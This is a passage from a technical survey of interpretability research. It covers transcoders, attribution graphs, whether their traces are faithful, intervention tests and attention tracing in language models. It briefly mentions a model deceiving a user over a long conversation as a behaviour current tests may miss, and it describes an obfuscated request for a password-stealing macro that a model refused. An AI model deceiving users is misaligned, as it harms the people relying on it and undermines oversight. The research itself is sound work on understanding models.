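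The penalty described earlier depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. If a feature writes to N layers with decoders of length 1, the joined vector has length √N. Writing to 16 layers therefore gives a length of 4, whereas 16 separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 16. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the effect of the extra length.

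Compressing several steps into one usually requires many more features, because even a short chain of logical conditions can expand into a long list of cases. These extra features add little to the penalty if each input activates only a few of them, since the penalty applies to active features and not to the size of the dictionary. But a transcoder has a limited number of features. If the argument is right, shortcuts should therefore be most likely where the number of common cases is small enough for the transcoder to cover, as with memorised text.

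### Indirect evidence from language models

If the argument is right, cross-layer transcoders for language models should rely heavily on their early layers. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers trained all the per-layer transcoders jointly too, so joint training can't explain the difference.

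They next compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts, though they also give the number as 45. The prompts were memorised passages, text they wrote themselves and sentences from the internet. In the per-layer graphs, every part of the model contributed about equally to the most likely output token. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers.

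Both results fit the theory, but they could also mean the cross-layer design is working as intended, since collapsing chains like the Copenhagen one shifts activity and influence towards early layers. The two Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so other differences in training could also have contributed. The shift towards early layers would be evidence against faithfulness only if the model does something in the later layers that the graph leaves out.

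The study's main example of such an omission is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features contribute to this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. In this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text.

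The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its features that promote "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers that detect individual tokens or are nearly always on. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the passage.

To check whether the verb-list features were real, the researchers generated 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of them and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering the model against these features changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, steering also switched the model to words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

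These results suggest that the model represents something about verb form that is not specific to the MIT licence, so the cross-layer graph probably omits a real intermediate step. They don't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct. Steering shows that changing activations along a direction affects the output, but not how much the model relied on that direction for this prompt. The researchers accept that the model might have memorised the passage, in which case the extra structure would be an artefact of the per-layer transcoder. One reader objected that the cross-layer transcoder may simply have missed one feature. The researchers replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic, but a single passage isn't enough to establish this.

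Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the layer and model). They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't match the original computation. However, a concept that the model does compute across several layers might not match a single neuron either, so this measure could count faithful features as unfaithful.

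### What faithfulness should require

The study also led to a disagreement about what makes a surrogate unfaithful. One reader argued that a trace's faithfulness matters only because an unfaithful trace leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. On this view, the toy example needed a test with inputs other than 1 and −1, like the one in the last row of the table, and there would have been little wrong with the surrogate if it had predicted the right output on every such input.

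The researchers think faithfulness requires more than this. In their example, which resembles the two sorting procedures described earlier, one model might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Testing the models on unusual inputs would never tell them apart. The researchers consider a circuit faithful only if it contains the intermediate steps the model takes.

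The right standard depends on what the trace is for. The first is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs, although it is hard to find enough unusual inputs to test. The second is needed for claims about the process itself, such as that a model works out an intermediate result instead of recalling an answer. It is also needed to predict the effects of editing the model, because an edit can change one intermediate step without changing the input, as in the second row of the table.

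Bushnaq and colleagues define the term even more strictly. They call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if the parts needed for an input produce the network's output no matter which other parts are removed. The adversarial search described earlier tests for this. Their definition applies to pieces of the network's own weights, and they object to transcoders partly because transcoders don't have such pieces. A transcoder's features have a different mathematical form from the layer they replace, which makes it hard to turn a trace into a precise edit of the model's weights or to predict behaviour on a different kind of data.

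*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of their method, reports that it recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks with only small errors. Some of these networks used superposition, and in others the mechanism was spread over more than one layer. These results are encouraging for weight decomposition, but the toy networks are about as far from a deployed language model as the XOR network is.

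### Attempts to remove the incentive

The XOR researchers think the most promising fix is to penalise a feature's decoder separately for each layer, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is about N instead of √N. They had not tried this. Another researcher tried it on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, a family of open models, and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. It also made the strength of the penalty harder to set. The trial was informal and did not test whether any circuit was correct, but it gives no reason to think that the fix works.

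A second proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts, but not the one in the XOR network, where the skipped step was in the next layer. Training would also take much less compute, because in a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400.

The researchers also suggest rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a related idea in per-layer transcoders by starting each feature's encoder at a direction taken from one of the layer's neurons instead of a random one. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, training converged faster, and 92% of features ended up with an encoder that resembled a neuron, compared with 11% from random starts. Much of that increase follows directly from the starting point, though, and a feature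 whose encoder resembles a neuron can still have the wrong connections.

Until a fix works, users of cross-layer transcoders can test for skipped steps by blocking the signal from one layer to the next. Blocking it should leave the behaviour mostly intact if the layers only reinforce the same feature, but destroy the behaviour if the later layer transforms what the earlier one computed. This test is easy in the XOR network because each value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers first have to identify the intermediate signal, which the transcoder may have missed.

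### Larger networks with known parts

Tests on networks with a few neurons don't show whether transcoders do better on realistic data. *Sparse Transformer* uses a more realistic network whose mechanism is still known, a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, so the layer's output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors. The researchers trained a transcoder on one layer with the same number of features and the same limit of eight, so it could have copied the layer exactly.

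The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 0.01. The researchers also matched each neuron's output vector with the closest one in the transcoder, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The sparse autoencoder's average was lower, at 0.465. Rarely active neurons may explain part of the gap between the transcoder's low error and its moderate similarity, because they barely affect the error but count as much as any others in the average similarity. Even so, the transcoder's near-perfect reconstruction did not mean that it had found the layer's actual parts.

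This test covers the parts of one layer but not the circuits that connect them. To test circuits, researchers can write a short program and turn it into a transformer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how an existing benchmark, InterpBench, does this. A compiler called Tracr translates the program into a transformer's weights. These weights look unlike those of ordinary models, so a second transformer is trained to carry out the same computation with more realistic weights. The training ties each step of the program to a particular component and penalises any contribution from the others.

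*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on this benchmark to test whether AI agents can explain what the components of a circuit do. Its collection has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. Researchers could also use models like these to test attribution graphs, by checking whether each step of the program appears in the graph. However, the circuits average about two labelled components each, so most would be of little use for testing whether a graph preserves a long chain of steps.

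In a full-sized language model, the closest equivalent to a network whose mechanism is known is a single mechanism that earlier research has worked out in detail. In Llama 3.1 8B, other researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the same layer in three open transcoders and found neuron features for these neurons. Removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features also wrote to the part of the residual stream that carries the result, but they had no strong effect on the answer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them an artefact of training. Both kinds of feature can appear as nodes in an attribution graph, and in this case comparing them with the known neurons distinguished the two.

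## Intervention tests on language models

Perturbation tests on real language models suggest that surrogates are fairly good at identifying which units matter. They are less reliable at estimating how strongly one unit affects another, especially when the two are many layers apart.

### Changing a feature in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues test attribution graphs by changing a feature's activation and inserting the result into the original model. They first run the model normally and record every MLP layer's output. Next, they choose a range of layers, calculate how the change would alter the feature's contribution to each layer's output, and adjust the recorded outputs to match. They then hold the outputs in that range at the adjusted values and let the model compute the later layers.

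Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. If a cross-layer feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 2's output partly causes layer 3's in the original model, then changing layer 2 already changes layer 3. Adding the feature's own contribution to layer 3 would count the same effect twice. However, holding the outputs fixed also suppresses any real knock-on effects through the MLP layers inside the range.

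The experiments also hold attention patterns at their original values. They therefore compare the surrogate with a partly frozen version of the model and cannot reveal errors from ignoring changes in attention.

### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence on the output, summed over all its paths, best predicted the change in the model's output, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. The longer paths in these graphs therefore contain some information about the model.

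They also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much ablating the first feature changed the second's activation. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. On three example prompts, few feature pairs had a large influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

This is good evidence that the graphs pick out the stronger interactions, but it does not show that the numbers on the edges are right. A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly with measured effects of 1, 10 and 100. The comparison also used absolute values because influence has no sign, so a pair could count as a match even if the graph showed excitation and the ablation showed inhibition.

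### Errors grow with distance

In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. Some perturbations changed an earlier feature, while others pushed the residual stream along a feature's encoder vector or in a random direction. They consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic, because random directions may have little effect on the model and the surrogate is most sensitive along encoder directions.

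One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. To see how these figures relate, suppose the true change has length 1 and the predicted change has length r. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared error is

1 + r² − 2 · r · 0.8

If the surrogate predicts the size of the change exactly (r = 1), the error is 0.4. The reported error could therefore come entirely from direction, with the predicted change about 37 degrees off. Predicting no change (r = 0) would give an error of 1. A prediction three times too large (r = 3), still about 37 degrees off, would give an error of 5.2.

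The surrogate's errors in size grow much faster over later layers than its errors in direction. Ameisen and colleagues describe compounding errors as having a gradual effect on direction but a potentially catastrophic effect on size. They suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation divisors, which can't grow with the residual stream to dampen a perturbation.

Larger transcoders were slightly less accurate about the direction of these changes and made larger errors in their size as the errors compounded. This fits the earlier evidence that larger transcoders' slopes match the original layer's less well.

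Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders scored similarly on cosine similarity, but per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation. With the largest dictionaries, the per-layer transcoders' errors then grew slightly faster over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders produce graphs with much better replacement scores, but they showed no comparable advantage in mechanistic faithfulness on this test.

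Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers later. Claims about nearby layers are therefore more reliable than claims about distant ones, such as that a feature in layer 2 controls one in layer 15.

### Shorter paths and missing steps

Errors build up along a path, so cross-layer graphs should benefit from having shorter ones. In the earlier comparison, their paths averaged 2.3 steps, against 3.7 for the other graphs. Ameisen and colleagues think the shorter paths may explain why errors grow slightly more slowly in the largest cross-layer transcoders.

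Some of the missing steps may be real, though. In the Copenhagen example, the chain of Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph also activates a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph can't show this interaction because it collapses the chain.

Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model contains the same loop, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful in this case. One could check for the loop by suppressing the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original model and seeing whether the later Copenhagen features weaken. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the shorter graph is a helpful summary or a misleading one.

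### Confirmations that are nearly automatic

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments that seem to confirm an attribution graph could hardly have failed. In an earlier example, a layer-3 feature with an activation of 2 had an edge of 1.0 to a layer-5 feature. If researchers reverse the layer-3 feature's activation to −2 and hold the MLP outputs of layers 3 and 4 at the adjusted values, the edge becomes −1.0, so the layer-5 feature's input falls by 2.0.

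Apart from normalisation, this result follows from arithmetic, because the researchers changed the residual stream directly and the target's input is computed from the stream with fixed weights. That input would fall even if layer 4 of the original model never responded to anything the source feature represents. An experiment like this would also have seemed to confirm the one-step shortcut in the XOR network.

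If a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token, then inhibiting A will inhibit B almost automatically. The effects on C and the token are the real test of the graph, because the original model has to produce them.

The researchers' choice of settings also makes a positive result more likely. They usually change a whole group of features at once and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. For each group, they try ranges that end at different layers and use the one with the largest effect on the output. They also adjust the strength of the intervention. In the "DAG" example, reversing the activation of the feature for saying "A" as the second letter had little effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a visible effect.

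Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They may be right, but a strong enough intervention could also produce an effect through features that contribute little on the prompt.

Some of the results are harder to explain by the choice of settings. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two paths to "basketball", one from the words "plays" and "sport" and one from "Michael Jordan". Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the output but a much smaller effect on the other group of features. The smaller effect is better evidence for separate paths, because the researchers chose the settings only for their effect on the output.

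### Frozen gradients and large changes

*Activation patching* is the standard check for surrogates that freeze the network's own nonlinearities. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. Because each component requires a separate run, they often use *attribution patching* instead, which estimates the effects from a gradient.

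*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether frozen gradients give better estimates than ordinary ones. It used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, a task in which the model should, for example, complete "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles.

Frozen gradients matched activation patching better in all eight models, which had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

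Frozen slopes can be wrong even for tiny changes, but patching makes a large change, for which the true gradient can be less accurate than frozen slopes. Suppose a normalisation step divides a vector by its length, and the output is the first entry of the result. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at (1, 0) is zero, so it predicts no change, while holding the length fixed at 1 predicts the drop exactly.

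The true gradient at (1, 0) is zero, so it predicts no change. This is because lengthening the vector doesn't change the normalised result, and a tiny sideways move barely changes its first entry. With the divisor frozen at 1, the gradient is (1, 0) and correctly predicts a change of −1. Results in real models won't be this exact, but earlier work had also attributed the failure of ordinary gradients in the residual stream to normalisation.

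Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores across all dimensions of each component's output, so these correlations describe whole components. They do not show that frozen gradients are as accurate for single neurons or for the connections between them.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested frozen gradients on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs, with the remaining MLP neurons set to their average activations.

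A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating the circuit removed almost all of that preference. The ablation did not include the attention layers, so these neurons are only part of the mechanism. Frozen gradients outperformed the slower integrated gradients in almost all settings.

Circuits built from the activations inside the MLP layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of those layers' output vectors. Arora and colleagues say that earlier work made neurons look worse than they are by using the output vectors when comparing neurons with learned features.

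In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the same behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the features alone were not sufficient. The feature circuits found with frozen gradients and with integrated gradients were about equally faithful.

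Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study that Anthropic researchers had done with cross-layer transcoders. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it can answer by first working out that the state is Texas and then recalling that its capital is Austin. The frozen trace of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct selected 257 neurons for this question. Arora's team picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups in the original study.

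A different model, different units and a different kind of surrogate led to the same groups, which is encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups the earlier study had found.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group as in the transcoder experiments. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer.

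A follow-up avoided this problem by scaling one "say a capital" neuron by the same series of factors, from 0 to 2, on all 50 questions in its dataset. On most questions, steering this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is stronger evidence that the neuron has a consistent role, although it doesn't test the connections drawn to it.

### Comparing methods on a common benchmark

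The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, lets researchers compare tracing methods on the same tasks. It measures a circuit's ablation faithfulness at many sizes and combines the results into one number:

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

Here F(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections. A score of 0 is perfect. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 gets the same penalty as one with 0.8. The benchmark's other score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards faithfulness above 1.

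Arora and colleagues report these CMD scores for Llama 3.1:

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary gradients | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
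| Integrated gradients, varying the activation | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Frozen gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The paper describes frozen gradients as the best method on the benchmark, but on average they only tie with ordinary gradients. The paper also reports only the best-performing variant of its own method.

The tie is hard to reconcile with the huge improvement in GPT-2 Large. The methods may tie because the benchmark uses the estimated strengths only to rank connections, so a method can do well even if its estimates are far from the true effects. The benchmark also traces connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, so it does not show which method is better for individual neurons.

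*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark. Combining the results of several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Their success suggests that a single method's ranking is fairly noisy.

### Replacement values, thresholds and tasks

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed in 2024 that ablation scores depend on the details of the ablation. More recent results show that the choice of threshold and tasks can matter just as much.

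The value that replaces an ablated activation determines what the test measures. Suppose a neuron adds its activation directly to the difference between the two verbs' logits. Its activation is 6 on the prompt, 5 on average over the dataset, and 4 on the contrasting prompt. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the difference by 6, with the average by 1, and with the value from the contrasting prompt by 2.

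Another neuron might detect only that a verb should come next, and have the same activation for singular and plural subjects. Replacing its activation with the value from the contrasting prompt has no effect, so a circuit without it can still score well. Replacing the activation with zero might disrupt the later steps that choose the verb. Zero ablation can also put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, which makes the result harder to interpret.

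Comparisons between methods may be more stable than the scores. When Arora and colleagues repeated some of their agreement experiments with zero ablation, neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits, and frozen gradients still outperformed integrated gradients.

The faithfulness threshold can change which of two models appears simpler. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 small in two ways. One copy had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to make the model fail. Both copies identified indirect objects correctly more than 99% of the time. The number of connections needed to reach each level of faithfulness was:

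| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a 70% threshold, the ordinary model seems to have the smaller circuit, but at 95% it needs eight times as many connections as the adversarially trained model. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. Applying that cutoff would remove the reversal, but the size difference would still depend on the threshold. The study tested only a few circuit sizes, so the ties are approximate. It is a single-author preprint, but the advantage of adversarial training at high thresholds also appeared in other adversarially trained copies and with a second training dataset.

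The results also depend on the task. On indirect objects and arithmetic, all four gradient methods in the benchmark table score 0.01 or better, so these tasks barely distinguish them. On the harder science questions, their scores range from 0.15 to 0.37. Good results on a few simple tasks are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on untested behaviours.

Most of these tests also use short answers and prompts with a clear contrast, such as a singular and a plural subject. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave to future work free-form text and cases where no suitable contrasting prompt is known. Many behaviours that matter for safety, such as deceiving a user over a long conversation, would probably involve both.

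### What a high score leaves open about the connections

When researchers ablate every neuron outside a circuit, the neurons inside keep all their real connections to each other. The score therefore doesn't depend on which edges the circuit diagram shows or which way they point. If A and B each drive C separately in the model, a diagram that shows A driving B and B driving C gets the same score as the correct one.

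A second check is to ablate the circuit itself. When Gao and colleagues did this in their weight-sparse models, performance on the tasks dropped sharply. This shows that the model depends on the chosen units, but it doesn't show how they are connected.

Arora and colleagues also tried to evaluate the connections between neurons. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible connections per example, and kept only the strongest. With direct effects from frozen gradients, keeping about 100,000 connections gave more than 80% faithfulness. Total effects and integrated gradients did worse, which supports using direct effects in circuit diagrams.

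However, this test seems to measure the connections only indirectly. A neuron leaves the circuit when it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing connections, and the evaluation then sets it to its average, as before. A neuron with one remaining connection in each direction would therefore count as much as one with hundreds. The result would then show that the ranking of connections selects useful neurons, but not that the connections themselves are right.

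A stricter method ablates connections by changing what one component receives from another while leaving its other inputs alone. This can show that a set of connections is sufficient for the behaviour, but each remaining connection keeps its real strength, whatever the surrogate estimated. If the real strength is 2 and the surrogate's estimate is 0.5, the score is unaffected as long as the connection ranks high enough to stay in the circuit.

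Some connections may not have a single correct strength. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* shows that the effect of intervening on one path can depend on another path into the same component, as in the earlier example of a + b − ab. What each component does is a separate question. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but rarely whether an explanation of what they do is correct.

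To check an edge, researchers have to change its source in the original model, measure the change in its target, and compare the size and sign of that change with the surrogate's prediction. They also need to choose the intervention's strength and layer range in advance, and let the layers between the source and target respond normally. The feature-to-feature test with a correlation of 0.72 comes closest to this, but it checked only the ranking of effects, with attention frozen and some MLP outputs held fixed.

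## Prompts on which the trace misses the computation

A surrogate can do well on average and still miss the step that decides the output on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe four such cases. They also say they took their main examples from prompts where attention was not the interesting part of the computation, and that on many other prompts frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". Their published successes are therefore a poor guide to how often the method works.

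### Copying a name

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. These edges show that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

Earlier work on small transformers suggests a reason. These models repeat text using *induction heads*, which rely on an earlier attention head to record at each token which token came before it. "Sally" therefore carries the information that it followed "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Sally" and copy it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method can't explain this, although older methods could.

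The trace lacks the explanation because the surrogate freezes attention. Suppose the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" with a weight of 0.8. If someone removed the information that "Sally" followed "Aunt", the weight would probably fall in the real model, but the surrogate would keep it at 0.8 and still copy "Sally" just as strongly.

### Choosing an answer

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. In the graph, this answer comes from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)", along with a direct path from the token "B". No node shows how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

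The researchers later found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They guessed that the model attends to whichever option has these features, but they could not test this with a graph that freezes attention. This omission is worse than the one in the "Aunt Sally" graph, because someone who saw only this graph might not be able to tell whether the model knew the date or always preferred B.

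### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain where attention heads attend. Before a head produces an attention pattern, it calculates a score for each pair of positions. The score for position q reading from position k is

score = x_qᵀ · W · x_k

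where x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix for that head. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of parts, and the terms add up to the score. (Normalisation and some ways of encoding position complicate this.)

For the World War II question, the terms for a head at option B might look like this, with invented numbers:

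| Part at the final position | "Correct answer" feature at B | Everything else at B |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiple-choice answer comes next" feature | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Bias | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The score is 4.4, and most of it comes from the pair in the top left.

The terms behind a position's score explain that score but not the whole attention pattern, because each position's weight also depends on the other positions' scores. The head computes the weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose position B scores 4.4. If A and C score 2.4 each, B gets a weight of 0.79. If A's score rises to 4.4, B's weight drops to 0.47, although B's score and the terms behind it are unchanged. The method can list the terms for every position, but researchers still have to find by hand which other positions have an important effect on the weight.

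They also need to know which heads carried a given edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially. With 20 heads per layer and five layers in between, there are 21⁵ or about 4 million routes, since a route can pass through any one head or skip the attention layer. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. A head's contribution to an edge is then

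a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · O · V · v_s) · A

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, V and O are the matrices with which the head reads and writes, and A is its attention weight between the two positions.

Transcoders were used to make effects through MLP layers linear. Without them, these effects are nonlinear, so an edge that passes through an MLP layer may hold only very close to the original prompt. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because the alternatives they tried, which kept transcoders, produced graphs dominated by error nodes.

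### What the extended graphs recovered

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name favoured tokens that were names, especially names of aunts or uncles. Earlier heads had supplied the information about which names belonged to aunts or uncles by attending from first names to the titles before them.

Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the score calculations of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. A surrogate with frozen attention would have predicted no change, because this intervention acts only through the attention pattern.

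The intervention had to cover between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads compensate for the ones that stop attending. If so, perturbation tests that hold attention fixed can make an intervention look more powerful than it is when the model runs normally.

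In the World War II question, the heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features at B and adding them at A or C, and they consider the mechanism validated. The extended graph explains how the model selected the option it had marked as correct, but only partly explains what activated the "correct answer" features. Their inputs seemed to include features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid how information from the question reached the answer.

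When asked to say yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism a reader might expect, in which the model recalls that bananas are yellow and compares that with the colour in the question. In both cases, features on "banana" fed the features that led to the answer, but differences in what the "banana" features contributed did not explain why the answers differed.

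The heads that carried the information did differ. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it didn't. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the inputs to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model first worked out the answer.

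### Later work on attention

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined the head that selected the multiple-choice answer, this time on a broad range of text. None of the examples with the strongest responses were multiple-choice questions, so "answer selection", though a reasonable description of the head on one prompt, was too narrow in general. The head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it, whether the task was choosing an answer, classifying sentiment or following a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

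Explaining individual examples can also suggest too broad a rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second token to the first. The feature pairs were consistent with the head doing this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

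Luger and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to break an attention layer into sparse, faithful parts, as transcoders imperfectly do for MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attempts this with Lorsa, a trained sparse substitute for attention layers. The research group OpenMOSS has combined Lorsa with transcoders. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), the website Neuronpedia now lets people generate graphs that use this combination for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

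The graphs include attention features as nodes and list the feature pairs behind each one's attention. But Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, so these pairs explain attention in the substitute. Researchers would still have to check whether the same pairs explain attention in the original model.

A different approach is to simplify the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention until only 0.22% of the connections between tokens remained active. Its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the connection between the "large" features and the output "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. Attributing a whole graph's edges to attention took several minutes instead of several hours.

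The sparse model's circuit agreed with what Kamath and colleagues had found for a similar prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is some evidence that the training preserved the mechanism. But the circuit was found in the altered model, and a nearly unchanged loss doesn't show that the original GPT-2 worked the same way.

### A trace that ends in error nodes

One prompt asks for an Office macro to find and steal passwords. It is written in scrambled letters and capitals, with words such as "SEaRChEs", and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active where the model's reply begins, and a reader would want to know which part of the request activated them. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so the trace ends there and explaining attention would not have helped.

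The likely cause is that the transcoder was trained on little text like this, so it reconstructs the MLP outputs poorly. The model presumably detected something in the request that the transcoder has no features for. The error-corrected surrogate still refuses, so its output doesn't reveal the problem.

*The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, reports that in many cases error nodes are too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

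### Features that matter because they are off

Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the prompt contains a familiar name or a question the model can answer. To explain why the model answers a question or hallucinates an answer, we need to know what kept these features off. An attribution graph includes only active features, so by default it omits the suppressed ones.

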